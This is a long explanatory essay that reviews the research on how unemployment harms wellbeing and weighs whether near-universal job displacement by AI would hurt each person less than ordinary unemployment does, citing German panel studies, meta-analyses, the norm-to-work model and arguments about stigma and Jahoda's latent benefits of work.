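# Would near-universal AI job displacement hurt wellbeing less than ordinary unemployment?

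## What is being compared, and how much ordinary unemployment hurts

People who lose their jobs usually become much less satisfied with their lives, and the lost pay explains only part of the drop. Researchers have studied this since the 1930s, mostly in countries where most people who want a job have one. They didn't design those studies to find out whether, if artificial intelligence took over most paid work and nearly everyone lost their jobs together, each person would suffer as much as an unemployed person does today. Some argue that much of the harm comes from stigma, self-blame and comparison with people who still work, so it would shrink if almost everybody were in the same position. Others reply that jobs also provide things such as routine and company, which people would miss even if most of their neighbours had lost them too.

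*Ordinary unemployment* means being out of work and looking for it while most people of working age have jobs. *Near-universal displacement* means that AI does most paid work and most adults are permanently unable to find a job. It is hypothetical, since the US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

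The unemployment rate would be a poor gauge of near-universal displacement, because statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In November, the rate fell even though the US economy lost jobs, because thousands of workers had dropped out of the labour market (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). If there were no jobs to find, most people would presumably stop searching, and the official rate could be low while hardly anyone worked. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review of how people fare without jobs, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) treat evidence on the unemployed as most relevant to *uneven* displacement, where some people lose their work and others keep it.

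### Three questions that get mixed up

The claim that shared displacement would "hurt less" can mean at least three things. It can mean that each displaced person would suffer a smaller *unemployment penalty*, which is the fall in wellbeing that comes from being unemployed rather than employed. It can mean that displaced people would be better off than today's unemployed in absolute terms, not just closer in wellbeing to people who still had jobs. Or it can mean that the total harm across everyone would be smaller.

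The wellbeing gap between employed and unemployed people can narrow even if the unemployed feel no better. In a hypothetical country of 100 adults, 95 work and rate their lives at 7.5 out of 10, while 5 are unemployed and rate theirs at 6.3, a gap of 1.2 points. AI then displaces 75 of the workers. All 80 people without work now rate their lives at 6.3, as the unemployed did before, but the 20 who still have jobs are afraid of losing them and have slipped to 6.8. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that the unemployment penalty had fallen to 0.5 points, entirely because the employed had become less happy.

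Meanwhile, the total shortfall from the old level of 7.5 has risen from 6 points (5 people at 1.2 each) to 110 (80 people at 1.2 and 20 at 0.7). If sharing the fate did help, so that each displaced person lost only 0.6 points and the remaining workers lost nothing, the total would still be 48, eight times what it was. For the total to stay at 6, each displaced person could lose only 0.075 points, a sixteenth of the old loss. So someone can believe that stigma causes most of the harm from unemployment today and still expect mass displacement to do far more harm overall.

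Like the frightened workers in the example, real workers are less satisfied with life when unemployment is higher. *Unemployment and happiness* (Winkelmann, 2014) reports that in West Germany between 1984 and 2011, average life satisfaction among people with jobs was about 0.04 points lower for each extra percentage point of unemployment. The total harm also includes the effect on families. When German plant closures left workers unemployed, their partners lost around 0.3 points of life satisfaction, roughly a quarter of the workers' own loss, according to *Unemployment*, a chapter in a textbook on wellbeing.

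### The measures, and why they can disagree

Most of the evidence uses *life satisfaction*, a person's rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. *Affective wellbeing* is how people feel from moment to moment. Researchers measure it by prompting people on their phones at random times, or by asking them to reconstruct the previous day in a diary and rate their feelings in each episode. The *GHQ-12* is a twelve-question survey of psychological distress that researchers use to screen for problems such as anxiety and depression. Mortality doesn't depend on self-reports, which can be too positive, but it misses suffering that doesn't lead to death.

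These measures can diverge because rating a whole life requires a person to compare it with some standard of a good life, as Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021) point out in *Happiness, Work, and Identity*. Someone who believes adults should earn their living will immediately think of their missing job when rating their life, but probably not while eating lunch with a friend. Hetschko and colleagues therefore expect lost status and purpose to show up mainly in life ratings, and lost routine, contact and activity mainly in daily feelings. The separation is imperfect, since a bad mood also lowers the rating people give their lives.

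If that is right, the answer for AI depends largely on which measure of wellbeing is used. Compared with ordinary unemployment, shared displacement might raise people's life ratings, because they would no longer compare badly with those around them, but do little to reduce distress or lengthen life.

### The size of the penalty

The classic estimate comes from *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998), which used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of the same people, to study West German men aged 20 to 64 between 1984 and 1989. Gloomy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would distort a comparison between people with and without work. A *fixed-effects estimate* avoids this problem by comparing the same person at different times, so temperament and other stable traits don't affect the result. Life satisfaction fell by an average of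 1.19 points in the 312 cases where a man went from work to unemployment, and rose by an average of 1.12 in the 274 cases where a man went back to work. It hardly changed for men who stayed in work.

Some men may have quit *because* they had become miserable. The Winkelmanns found a fall of 1.40 points among men who had lost their jobs involuntarily and 0.89 among those who had left by choice, but there were too few cases to tell the two figures apart statistically. A later German analysis, summarised in *Unemployment*, found a fall of 0.8 points for workers whose company had closed and 0.6 for those who had resigned. About one point seems a fair estimate for Germany. The chapter compares a one-point drop to the effect of being widowed.

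Lost income accounts for less than a tenth of the damage from unemployment in the Winkelmanns' statistical model, which estimates whether a man rated his life above 7. With household income held constant, unemployment lowered the model's underlying index of satisfaction by 0.96. The coefficient on the logarithm of income was 0.13. German men typically lost 40% to 50% of their income on becoming unemployed, so the Winkelmanns multiplied 0.13 by a half and got 0.065 for the effect of the lost income. On those numbers, income accounts for about 6% of the damage and everything else for 94%. Taking the logarithm of a halved income properly gives 0.09, and a share nearer 9%. An earlier version of the paper, *Unemployment: Where Does It Hurt?*, put the share not due to income at 85% to 93%.

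The non-income share is probably somewhat lower than that. Reported household income fluctuates from year to year, which tends to weaken its measured effect in this kind of model, and people who lose a job also lose future earnings that this year's income does not reflect. *Unemployment* gives a typical ratio of non-income to income effects of two to one, which would make the non-income share about two thirds. Hetschko and colleagues cite an estimate that accounts for both current and future income, and the remaining harm is still equivalent to losing 80% of former income for men and 55% for women. None of these figures shows that money would stop mattering if displaced people had very little of it. German men who lost their jobs in the 1980s, for example, could usually count on about half their old household income.

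A bigger problem with the non-income share is that it is a residual, meaning whatever harm is left after accounting for lost income. It combines shame, comparison with employed friends, empty days, loss of contact with colleagues and worry about the future. The number is therefore consistent with shared displacement sparing people most of the harm or almost none of it.

The same data provide weak evidence that being *unemployed*, rather than just not working, is part of the harm. The model's penalty was 0.96 for unemployed men but 0.24 for men outside the labour force, meaning those neither working nor registered as unemployed. For men outside the labour force, the penalty disappeared over age 50, but between 30 and 49 it was 0.68, fairly close to the 0.92 for unemployed men of that age. Permanently displaced people with no jobs to look for would fit neither group well, since people outside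 the labour force are mostly early retirees, students, homemakers and people with disabilities.

Germany may also be on the high side. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) pooled 46 samples from 29 longitudinal studies of rich countries, published between 1990 and 2020. Its results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread, so that different questionnaires can be compared. A minus sign means that the unemployed do worse.

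| Comparison with the employed | Samples | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All wellbeing measures together | 27 | −0.32 |
| Life satisfaction | 11 | −0.25 |
| Mental health, all measures | 20 | −0.22 |
| GHQ-12 only | 7 | −0.19 |
| Change in life satisfaction over time | 4 | −0.28 |
| Long-term unemployed, all measures | 14 | −0.76 |

Judging by the Winkelmanns' standard errors, one standard deviation of life satisfaction in their sample was about two points, so their 1.19-point fall would be a little under 0.6 standard deviations, twice the pooled figure for change. The conversion is rough, but the harm from unemployment evidently varies a lot. Gedikli and colleagues could attribute less than 1% of the variation between their samples to sampling and measurement error, and they would expect most true effects to lie between −0.69 and slightly above zero.

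Estimates for mental health are smaller and more consistent. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, pooled 38 longitudinal studies and found 0.19 standard deviations more symptoms among the unemployed, though they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Comparisons at a single point in time show a larger gap. *Factors associated with differences in perceived health among German long-term unemployed* cites an older pooled estimate that 34% of unemployed people have some psychological problem, against 16% of the employed. Part of that gap exists before anyone loses a job. In Gedikli and colleagues' data, low wellbeing predicted later unemployment more strongly than unemployment predicted later wellbeing, although only a few studies could be used to test this.

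People also vary widely around these averages. Winkelmann notes that nearly half of the people in the German panel who went from work to unemployment reported no fall in life satisfaction, while about 5% reported a fall of five points or more.

### Daily mood

The measures disagree most sharply in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, a 2009 working paper by Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues that was published in 2010. They interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. Everyone rated their life as a whole and also reconstructed the previous day, scoring four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings from 0 to 10 for each episode. A person's *net affect* for the day is their average pleasant score minus their average unpleasant score, weighted by how long each episode lasted.

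The employed rated their lives at 7.11 and the unemployed at 4.58, an enormous gap. Their net affect was 4.23 and 4.24.

Two effects cancelled out. Unemployed people enjoyed nearly every activity less than employed people did, including watching television, eating and seeing friends. If the employed had spent their time the same way but felt as the unemployed did during each non-work activity, their net affect would have been 0.45 lower. But the employed spent almost six hours of an average day working, which they rated among their least pleasant activities, while the unemployed could use those hours for other things. This difference in how they spent their time favoured the unemployed by 0.46. On Sundays, when few people work, the employed felt better than the unemployed.

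This comparison is between different people at one time, so it cannot show how losing a job changes someone's mood. The unemployed were younger and less educated than the employed, and all had been out of work for a long time. Only about 15% of the people approached took part. Other data give mixed results. In British diaries from 2014–15, Hoang and Knabe found that the unemployed enjoyed their days more on average than the employed. *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment* (Krueger 2012) found that the unemployed in the United States were sadder on an average day, and that their sadness fell when they went back to work. *Replication* (Hoang and Knabe 2021) reanalysed American data and also found the unemployed sadder, and in more pain, but the results depended heavily on the definition of employment and the feeling measured. When people in the German panel were asked in 2012 how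 often they had felt happy in recent weeks, the unemployed gave clearly lower answers.

Diary evidence suggests that unemployment damages daily mood, but less, and less consistently, than it damages life ratings. That limits how much being unemployed alongside nearly everyone else could improve people's days, since there is less harm to undo. People would still have the hours freed from work even if everyone were out of work, whatever happened to stigma.

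### Before, during and after

Winkelmann reports that in the German data, life satisfaction starts to fall a year or two before unemployment and drops most when unemployment begins. *Trajectories of Antidepressant Medication before and after the Onset of Unemployment* cites a Norwegian study of prescriptions in which the largest effect seemed to come while people were expecting to lose their jobs. A researcher who uses the last year of work as the baseline will therefore understate the loss in wellbeing.

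People also do not seem to get used to unemployment, though they adapt at least partly to many other life events. Among the Winkelmanns' men, those who stayed unemployed from one year to the next showed almost no change in wellbeing, and a longer run of German data in *Unemployment* shows people as unhappy after four years as when they first lost their jobs. It is less clear that wellbeing keeps falling, as the table's figure of −0.76 for the long-term unemployed might suggest. People with low wellbeing are slower to find work, so they make up a larger share of those still unemployed after two years, and Gedikli and colleagues' figure shrinks to −0.53 when they leave out two less direct estimates. The safer conclusion is that the penalty lasts as long as the unemployment does, which would be serious if displacement were permanent.

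Researchers disagree about whether the harm continues after people return to work. In the Winkelmanns' study, men who found work again regained 1.12 of the 1.19 points of life satisfaction they had lost. Winkelmann later followed 3,053 people who were unemployed in one survey year and worked continuously for four years on either side. Their satisfaction also rebounded, but four years later it was still below its original level. Researchers call this lingering loss *scarring*. One estimate in *Unemployment* is that each year out of work during the past five lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 points, which is small compared with the loss during unemployment itself.

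Researchers disagree about what the scar consists of. One explanation is that people who have lost one job fear losing the next. This is supported by the finding that the effect of past unemployment becomes much weaker once researchers allow for how insecure people feel at work. But retired people have no job to lose, and a 2019 study found that those who had retired out of involuntary unemployment were less satisfied than those who had retired straight from work, by more than their lower incomes would explain. This suggests that fear is not the whole explanation, though people who end their careers unemployed may have differed from other retirees for decades. Winkelmann mentions another possible explanation for people who do return to work, which is that some of them had to take worse jobs.

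Under near-universal displacement, a lasting change in mood and outlook could still hurt people who would never be hired again, but worse jobs and the fear of losing the next one could do them little harm.

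## The case that shared job loss would hurt each person less

Nearly all the unemployed people in those studies lived among people with jobs. If that causes much of the harm, someone who lost their job along with almost everyone else might suffer less than the unemployed German men the Winkelmanns studied, even with the same income and as little to do.

In *My last three years of work*, Balwit (2024) applies this argument to AI. Balwit, chief of staff to the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She accepts that unemployment makes people "sadder, sicker, and more anxious", but doubts that it has to. Unemployed people today have less money, and many are ashamed because they feel they should be working. She suspects that losing a job hurts more when it feels like a personal failing, or sets someone apart from their peers, than when everyone loses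 their jobs at the same time and for the same reason. She cites studies of plant closures and pandemic layoffs in support, but notes that in one closure study the expected pattern appeared only among men.

Balwit also points to people who seem content without jobs, such as retirees, students in summer and the landed gentry of early modern Europe, whose friends didn't work either. The gentry are a weak example because, as she acknowledges, nobody surveyed their wellbeing. Their idleness also marked them as superior to the people who worked for them, so their case doesn't show how idleness feels when everyone is idle.

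The philosopher Michael Hauskeller reaches a similar conclusion in Daily Philosophy's *Should We Fear Technological Unemployment?*. He thinks unemployment is devastating because people lose a decent income, lose social recognition and have more free time than they know how to fill. He assumes that incomes would continue if machines did all the work, and argues that people would keep their social recognition because "we will, after all, all be in the same situation". Only the free time would remain a problem, and he thinks people could learn to use it, as most retirees do.

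Hauskeller expects the change to be gradual, which he finds reassuring because people would have time to adjust. But in a gradual change, some people would lose their jobs years before others, so during those years the jobless would not all be "in the same situation" as their neighbours.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes unemployment as partly a loss of self-respect and status, and writes that people would have to "develop a culture that does not stigmatize idleness", in a Reddit answer reproduced in Afflictor's *I Think Eventually We Will Have Technological Unemployment*. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which superintelligent AI has made human labour obsolete. According to a review by Bayesian Investor (2024), he mentions retirement and the absence of child labour as neglected cases in which not working isn't a sign of failure. Hammerton (2024), in a review also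 titled *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom wants a "leisure culture" to prepare people for life without jobs and considers the loss of purpose from work "relatively superficial" compared with the problem of AI doing *everything* better than humans.

In Carroll's podcast interview *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia* (2020), Danaher, a legal scholar who wrote *Automation and Utopia*, discusses four things people get from work besides money: mastery of a skill, a community, a way to contribute and social recognition. He doubts that work is the only source of any of them. His argument is about finding substitutes for work, so it could hold even if only a few people were jobless. He also says that losing his own job would be a significant loss, because his work is so much a part of who he is.

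These writers mostly set aside the question of income. Balwit assumes that a universal basic income or other transfers would meet people's needs, and Danaher's article *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016) leaves out who would receive the gains from automation. Their optimism therefore depends on people having enough to live on. The think tank RethinkX adds more conditions by attributing the harm of unemployment today to people losing structure, status and connection suddenly and involuntarily, amid deprivation and stigma. Sharing the loss might remove the stigma, but people could still lose their jobs to AI suddenly and against their will.

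### Stigma, comparison and self-blame

Joblessness might be easier to bear when many people share it, for three reasons. The most familiar is that *stigma* would weaken. Most people believe that able adults should earn their living, and they may suspect that someone without a job is lazy or incompetent. Unemployed people expect this judgement and often share it. Hetschko and colleagues suggest that this stigma could explain why people who lose their jobs take part in fewer public activities.

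Suspecting jobless people of not wanting to work becomes less reasonable as joblessness spreads. Suppose that 2 adults in every 100 are unwilling to work. If 5 in 100 are jobless, 40% of the jobless are unwilling, so a suspicious neighbour will often be right. If 80 in 100 are jobless, only 2.5% of them are unwilling, and being out of work is almost no evidence about a person's character. Widespread joblessness also leaves fewer employed people to disapprove, and most of them have jobless friends and relatives.

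*Comparison* can hurt even when nobody disapproves. An unemployed woman whose friends talk about promotions and holidays is constantly reminded of what she is missing. If her friends lose their jobs too, her own life may look less like a failure by the standards around her. Hetschko and colleagues discuss a puzzling result from a 2009 study by Winkelmann, who found that people with more social ties lost just as much life satisfaction when they became unemployed as people with fewer. This may be because most of their friends had jobs, so seeing them made unemployment more painful as well as less lonely. If so, jobless friends would be more of a comfort. But Winkelmann would have found the same thing if friends, jobless or not, simply can't replace a job.

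Finally, people might stop *blaming themselves*. When a company dismisses one worker and keeps the rest, that worker will wonder what they did wrong. If AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, workers will have a much better explanation for losing theirs. Unemployed people may already look for explanations outside themselves. Hetschko and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people felt less control over their lives while unemployed than before or afterwards, and suggest that this may protect them from self-blame. But feeling powerless is unpleasant too, so this protection may have a downside.

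Unemployment can still hurt people who know they aren't to blame for it. Jacobin's *I Am Not to Blame for Unemployment Hell, and Neither Are You* (2026) is by someone who lost a university job when budget cuts eliminated the whole team. After seven months and a hundred applications, the writer calls the situation distressing but stresses that many others share it. The writer's unemployment benefits had also run out, so the essay can't show how someone with a secure income would feel.

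Stigma, comparison and self-blame can weaken separately. If AI replaced every translator but few other workers, translators would have little reason to blame themselves, but they would still have working friends to envy and might still meet strangers who thought they should retrain. Near-universal displacement should weaken all three.

### A model of the norm to work

The economists Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999), in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, put the weakening of stigma into a mathematical model. They assume that living off one's own work is a social norm, and that people feel it more strongly when more of the population follows it. Each adult chooses between working and living on a government transfer. Someone who could earn a wage *w* prefers to work if

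u((1 − t)w) > u(T) + μ − v(x)

The left side is the satisfaction (*u*) that the person gets from their wage after tax at rate *t*. On the right, *T* is the transfer, *μ* is the value of the extra free time, and *v(x)* is the discomfort of living on transfers when a share *x* of adults does so. This discomfort falls as *x* rises, so each person who stops working makes it slightly easier for the next to stop.

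This feedback can produce two stable outcomes with the same wages, taxes and transfers. In a hypothetical society of 100 adults, the discomfort is 4 × (1 − x), so it is 4 if nobody lives on transfers and 0 if everybody does. Before counting the discomfort, each person's *pull* towards transfers is u(T) + μ − u((1 − t)w). They work if the discomfort is greater than the pull.

| Adults | Pull towards transfers | Choice if 10% live on transfers (discomfort 3.6) | Choice if 70% live on transfers (discomfort 1.2) |
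|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with low wages | 5 | Transfers | Transfers |
| 60 with middling wages | 2 | Work | Transfers |
| 30 with high wages | −1 | Work | Work |

If people expect 10% to live on transfers, exactly 10% choose to, and if they expect 70%, exactly 70% do. The tipping point is 50%, where the discomfort equals the middle group's pull of 2. A small recession that pushed the share to 15% would leave the discomfort at 3.4, so the middle group would go back to work as soon as it could. A shock that pushed the share above 50% could lead the whole middle group to stay on transfers. The example keeps taxes and transfers fixed, which would be hard for a government with 70 people to support and 30 paying tax.

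The people on transfers in this model prefer not to work, but under near-universal displacement they would have no choice. The number of people without jobs would depend on what AI could do, so people's choices would no longer lead to one of two outcomes. People would also have a better excuse for not working, so their discomfort might be lower than *v(x)* even before most people had lost their jobs. Some of the displaced would have wanted to keep working even without any stigma.

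Suppose a high earner in the example, whose pull is −1, loses her job when 10% of adults live on transfers. She loses 1 for the job itself and 3.6 in discomfort, a total of 4.6. If 80% of adults live on transfers, the discomfort is only 0.8 and her total loss is 1.8. Job loss therefore hurts her about 60% less when it is widely shared. Someone in the middle group would lose 1.6 in the first case but gain 1.2 in the second, because he worked only to avoid the discomfort.

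I chose these numbers for illustration, and they build in the optimists' conclusion.

If jobs supply a lot besides pay and respect, the loss that remains after the discomfort has gone could be much larger than 1. In the model, sharing job loss with others changes only *v(x)*.

The norm might also take time to weaken. In *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics*, Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (2003) assume that it adjusts with a delay, so a temporary rise in unemployment can leave more people on benefits long afterwards. With such a delay, the first people to lose their jobs to AI would still face the norm from when nearly everyone worked. In the example, if joblessness jumped from 10% to 80% but people still felt the old norm, the high earner would at first lose 4.6 instead of 1.8.

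Lindbeck and colleagues also find that voters choose less generous benefits if the norm against living on benefits weakens as more people claim them. That would make voters less likely to support a generous basic income. This is less of a concern if there are hardly any jobs, because generous benefits could no longer tempt many people to stop working.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly the norm to work changes. Kades (2024), in *The Relationship Between the "Norm to Work" and Labor Market Outcomes*, used machine learning to sort about 4.3 million American tweets from 2011 to 2022 by the attitude to work they expressed. The share expressing the norm declined slowly, with no dramatic shift after Covid put huge numbers of people out of work. The results are preliminary, and the software classified only about 62% of test tweets correctly. Most people also expected the pandemic to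 end, which makes it an imperfect comparison for lasting job loss.

### Why losing a category might hurt

Stigma comes from other people, but someone can also feel that they have failed by their own standards. Hetschko and colleagues describe this with an idea that the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton brought into economics in 2000. They divide a person's wellbeing, *U*, into two parts:

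U = V + I

*V* covers what a person gets from things like consumption and free time. Hetschko and colleagues also include daily structure, activity and contact with coworkers in *V*. *I* is *identity utility*, the satisfaction of belonging to a social category and living up to its norms. It depends on the categories a person belongs to, what they do, their personal characteristics, how other people act, and the norms, which no individual can change.

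Between leaving education and retiring, most people belong to the category of working-age people, who are expected to have a job and provide for themselves. People with jobs rarely think about these norms. Losing a job brings the norms to mind just as the person starts to break them, so the failure strongly affects how they see themselves. Most can't escape by joining another category. Some parents can run a household instead, which may be one reason women on average suffer less from unemployment than men. Older workers can retire, and as Leeds University Business School's *Why unemployment* puts it, "no one looks down on a pensioner for not working".

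If being unemployed stopped being deviant, identity utility should recover while *V* stayed the same. People would rate their lives more highly without having any more money, structure or company. This could happen if the norm to work weakened, or if displaced people came to see themselves as a new category, like Hauskeller's retired humanity.

The norm of providing for oneself could be harder to change. Hetschko and colleagues argue that income support can lower identity utility because people who rely on it are not supporting themselves. Even if nobody felt idle in a world where almost everyone lived on transfers, people might still feel dependent. A basic income would help more if people saw it as something they were owed, as many see a pension.

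Some people's identities also depend on their particular work. Self-employed people lose more life satisfaction than employees when they become unemployed, even after researchers account for their greater financial losses, and Hetschko and colleagues suggest that their self-image suffers more. A baker who lost her bakery might feel less ashamed if her neighbours were jobless too, but she would still have lost the work her identity depended on.

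The diary studies fit this theory, but Hetschko and colleagues point out that worse income prospects could also lower people's life ratings more than their daily mood. If money worries explain the pattern, a secure income would help displaced people whether or not their neighbours had jobs.

### What would count against it

The argument has a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, company removes some of the harm. In the ambitious version, which Hauskeller and Balwit come close to, it removes most of the harm that money doesn't. Chan and colleagues take something like the modest view, expecting the penalty to ease if all of society stopped working but to persist if only some people did. Both versions make predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

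1. At the same income, unemployed people should feel better in places and periods with more unemployment. Clark's 2003 finding that unemployment did less damage to mental health in British regions where it was more common is encouraging, but a gap that narrows only because workers feel worse doesn't count.
2. Unemployment should hurt more where people believe more strongly in the norm to work. It should hurt less once someone reaches an age at which nobody expects them to have a job, even if their days and income stay the same.
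3. People who lose their jobs because a whole workplace closes should suffer less than people whose employer singled them out, provided that they lose similar amounts of money and take equally long to find work. If the two groups fare equally badly, self-blame is probably a small part of the harm.
4. Company should improve life ratings more than daily mood. If it improved mood just as much, identity would be a poor explanation, and something more practical, such as having friends who are free during the day, might be at work.
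5. Where nearly everyone has lost their work but still has enough to live on, people should be in much better shape than the ordinary unemployed. This is the hardest test for the ambitious version. If people in such places were just as apathetic and unhappy, stigma, comparison and self-blame could not account for most of the harm.

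## The case that it would hurt as much or more

Balwit and Hauskeller could be wrong for two reasons. Jobs may give people things, such as a reason to get up in the morning, that they would still lack if their neighbours lost their jobs too. Or unemployment may hurt mainly because it leaves people short of money, with poor prospects and little control over their lives, and mass displacement could make all of that worse. Critics often raise both objections together, but they have different implications for a basic income. Even a generous income would leave most of the harm in place if routine and purpose matter most, whereas it could remove most of the harm if money and control matter most, provided that people could rely on it.

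### What a job supplies besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who in the 1930s had helped to study an Austrian village where nearly everyone lost their work, developed the classic theory of what people miss. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, the *manifest* benefit of a job is a living, which is what people take the job for. But a job also has five *latent* benefits that hardly anyone has in mind when they apply:

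- *time structure*, because fixed hours divide up the day and make time off feel like time off
- *social contact*, usually with people outside the family
- *collective purpose*, meaning a part in something that nobody could achieve alone
- *status and identity*, including an answer to "what do you do?"
- *regular activity*, whether or not the person feels like it that day

Jahoda thought that unemployed people become distressed mainly because they lose these latent benefits.

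If nearly everyone were jobless, status could well recover and friends would be free during the day, but other people's joblessness wouldn't give anyone somewhere to be at nine o'clock or a task that others count on. Mass displacement might even remove some of the structure that unemployed people still have, because they now live among people whose working hours determine when friends are free and make Saturday feel different from Tuesday.

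Creed and Macintyre tested Jahoda's theory on unemployed Australians, against a rival theory by the psychologist David Fryer in which lack of money causes most of the harm. Neither theory explained the results by itself. Financial strain was the best predictor of people's wellbeing. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, while social contact and regular activity did not. This is a mixed result for Jahoda, especially since status is the benefit that optimists expect people to recover. The study also surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether a lack of structure lowers wellbeing or results from low wellbeing.

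Other research suggests that people don't need jobs to have a social life. According to Chan and colleagues, unemployed Europeans don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and in some surveys they are more likely than other people to be highly sociable. They do give up clubs and expensive outings, but largely because they can't afford them.

Chan and colleagues add mental exercise to the benefits of work that Jahoda listed. Comparisons between countries with different retirement policies indicate that retiring early causes a significant drop in cognitive ability, and later studies in the US and Britain support this finding. Having more jobless neighbours seems unlikely to prevent that drop.

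### Would people give up their jobs for the same money?

If people value the latent benefits of work highly, they should refuse to give up their jobs for the same money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) asked workers about this in a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. It offered them a guaranteed income of 60% of their current salary if they quit, with benefits such as pensions and healthcare preserved, then raised the offer in steps of ten percentage points up to 120%.

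A slight majority of respondents would quit their jobs if they were still paid 80% of their salary, about 65% would for 90%, and about 75% would for full salary. But 20% refused even 120%. That share was 16% in Britain, 18% in Denmark and the United States, and 29% in India, where the online sample was mostly graduates in office jobs. People on low incomes refused about as often as people on high incomes.

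Jacobs writes the income that someone would need in order to quit as

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

*M* is the worker's current pay, *N_W* is the non-monetary value they get from working, *N_NW* is the non-monetary value they would get from not working, and *α* is how much they value extra money. The fraction is what the job is worth to them besides its pay, and it is negative for anyone who would quit if they still received 90% of their salary. So by Jacobs' formula, about two thirds of workers think they would be better off without their job, even with 10% less money.

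Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary but not sufficient, because so many people value their work for its meaning, company or status. That fits the fifth who refused every offer, but most of the others seem to think full pay would more than make up for losing the job.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most about work. Among those who put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who put pay and benefits first. When the estimates include those who refused, the purpose-driven workers need roughly 5% to 6% of salary more to leave than the pay-driven workers do, or about $3,000 to $3,600 a year on a $60,000 salary.

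That is tiny compared with the estimate, cited by Hetschko and colleagues, that the non-income harm of unemployment is equivalent to losing 80% of former income for men and 55% for women. If workers expected quitting to feel anything like that, few would quit in exchange for their current pay. Either they are bad at predicting how they would feel, or leaving on a guaranteed income lacks most of what makes unemployment painful. The survey can't show which is true, because nobody quit. As Jacobs notes, respondents also give up nothing by telling a pollster that they love their job too much to leave.

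The offer also differed from near-universal displacement because people would be leaving only their current job. When asked separately how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income, 55% of those who most valued status said they would look for other paid work or start a business, as did 39% of those who cared most about pay. If AI did most paid work, many of those plans would fail. But quitting today also means watching friends carry on working, which may put some people off the offer.

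Many people also believe that work matters in ways their willingness to quit doesn't reflect. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 70% of American workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. Of all adults, 65% agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. These are opinions about what would happen, and most of the people who hold them have never lived on full pay without a job.

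### Work could lose its meaning before it disappears

AI could also make jobs less satisfying for the people who keep them. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper issued in July, models workers who care not only about pay but also about producing something useful and knowing that it depended on them. If a machine can do the same task, the product is as useful as before, but the worker makes less of a difference, even if the employer never uses the machine.

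Suppose a translator will take a job only if it is worth at least $75,000 a year to her. The salary is $60,000, she values the usefulness of her translations at $5,000, and she values being the person who makes them possible at $10,000. A machine would cost $65,000 a year, so her employer keeps her. But once she knows about the machine, that role is worth only $2,000 to her. The employer would now have to pay her $68,000, so the machine is cheaper. In Gans' model, a machine can therefore displace a worker who was cheaper before she knew about it. If an existing contract fixes her pay, she may stay even though the job is now worth less to her. A developer could profit from demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, because the demonstration raises the pay that human workers require.

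How much this matters depends on how strongly real workers care about making a difference, which a theoretical model can't establish. If they care a lot, the wellbeing gap between people with and without jobs would narrow because jobs had become worse, and displaced people would be no better off.

The same logic may extend to the things people do instead of paid work. An unemployed person today can help children learn to read and know that they might not have learned otherwise. If an AI tutor could teach them better, volunteering might feel pointless too. In this way, near-universal displacement could hurt more than ordinary unemployment, even with no stigma and plenty of money. The economist Ioana Marinescu explains in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that Danaher calls this broken link between what people do and what happens in the world the "severance problem". She expects the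 happiness and meaning that jobs provide to be harder to replace than the income.

But people don't always need to make a difference. Many knit jumpers or play chess, though machines do both better. Marinescu's own example is the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets and finds meaning in doing it carefully. She thinks his attitude matters more than the particular work, which suggests that someone could find similar meaning in a garden or a knitting circle.

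The work AI takes may also be more rewarding than the work earlier machines took. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2013 the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying and meaningful, but that by 2023 this was no longer true. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found that the tasks workers associate with happiness or a sense of agency may be disproportionately exposed to AI. If so, studies of factory closures could understate what a teacher or therapist would lose.

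### People who choose to stop working

Said (2026) reports in *You don't want luxury unemployment* that when people stop working voluntarily, their life satisfaction falls 64% as much as that of people who stop involuntarily. It should not fall if unemployment hurts because it is humiliating to lose a job that your peers still have. Said concludes that making unemployment universal would not remove most of the harm.

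Said gives no source for the 64%, but it almost certainly comes from the Winkelmanns' study of West German men, which he cites for other claims. In that study, life satisfaction fell by 0.89 points among men who had left their jobs by choice and by 1.40 points among those who had lost them involuntarily, a ratio of 0.64.

Said relies too heavily on this figure. The Winkelmanns found no statistically significant difference between the two falls, so the true ratio could be much lower or close to 100%. More importantly, the men who left by choice became unemployed rather than retired, so other people would still have expected them to find another job. Some may have felt humiliated when they couldn't. Others may have quit because they were already miserable, which would make the fall look smaller than it was.

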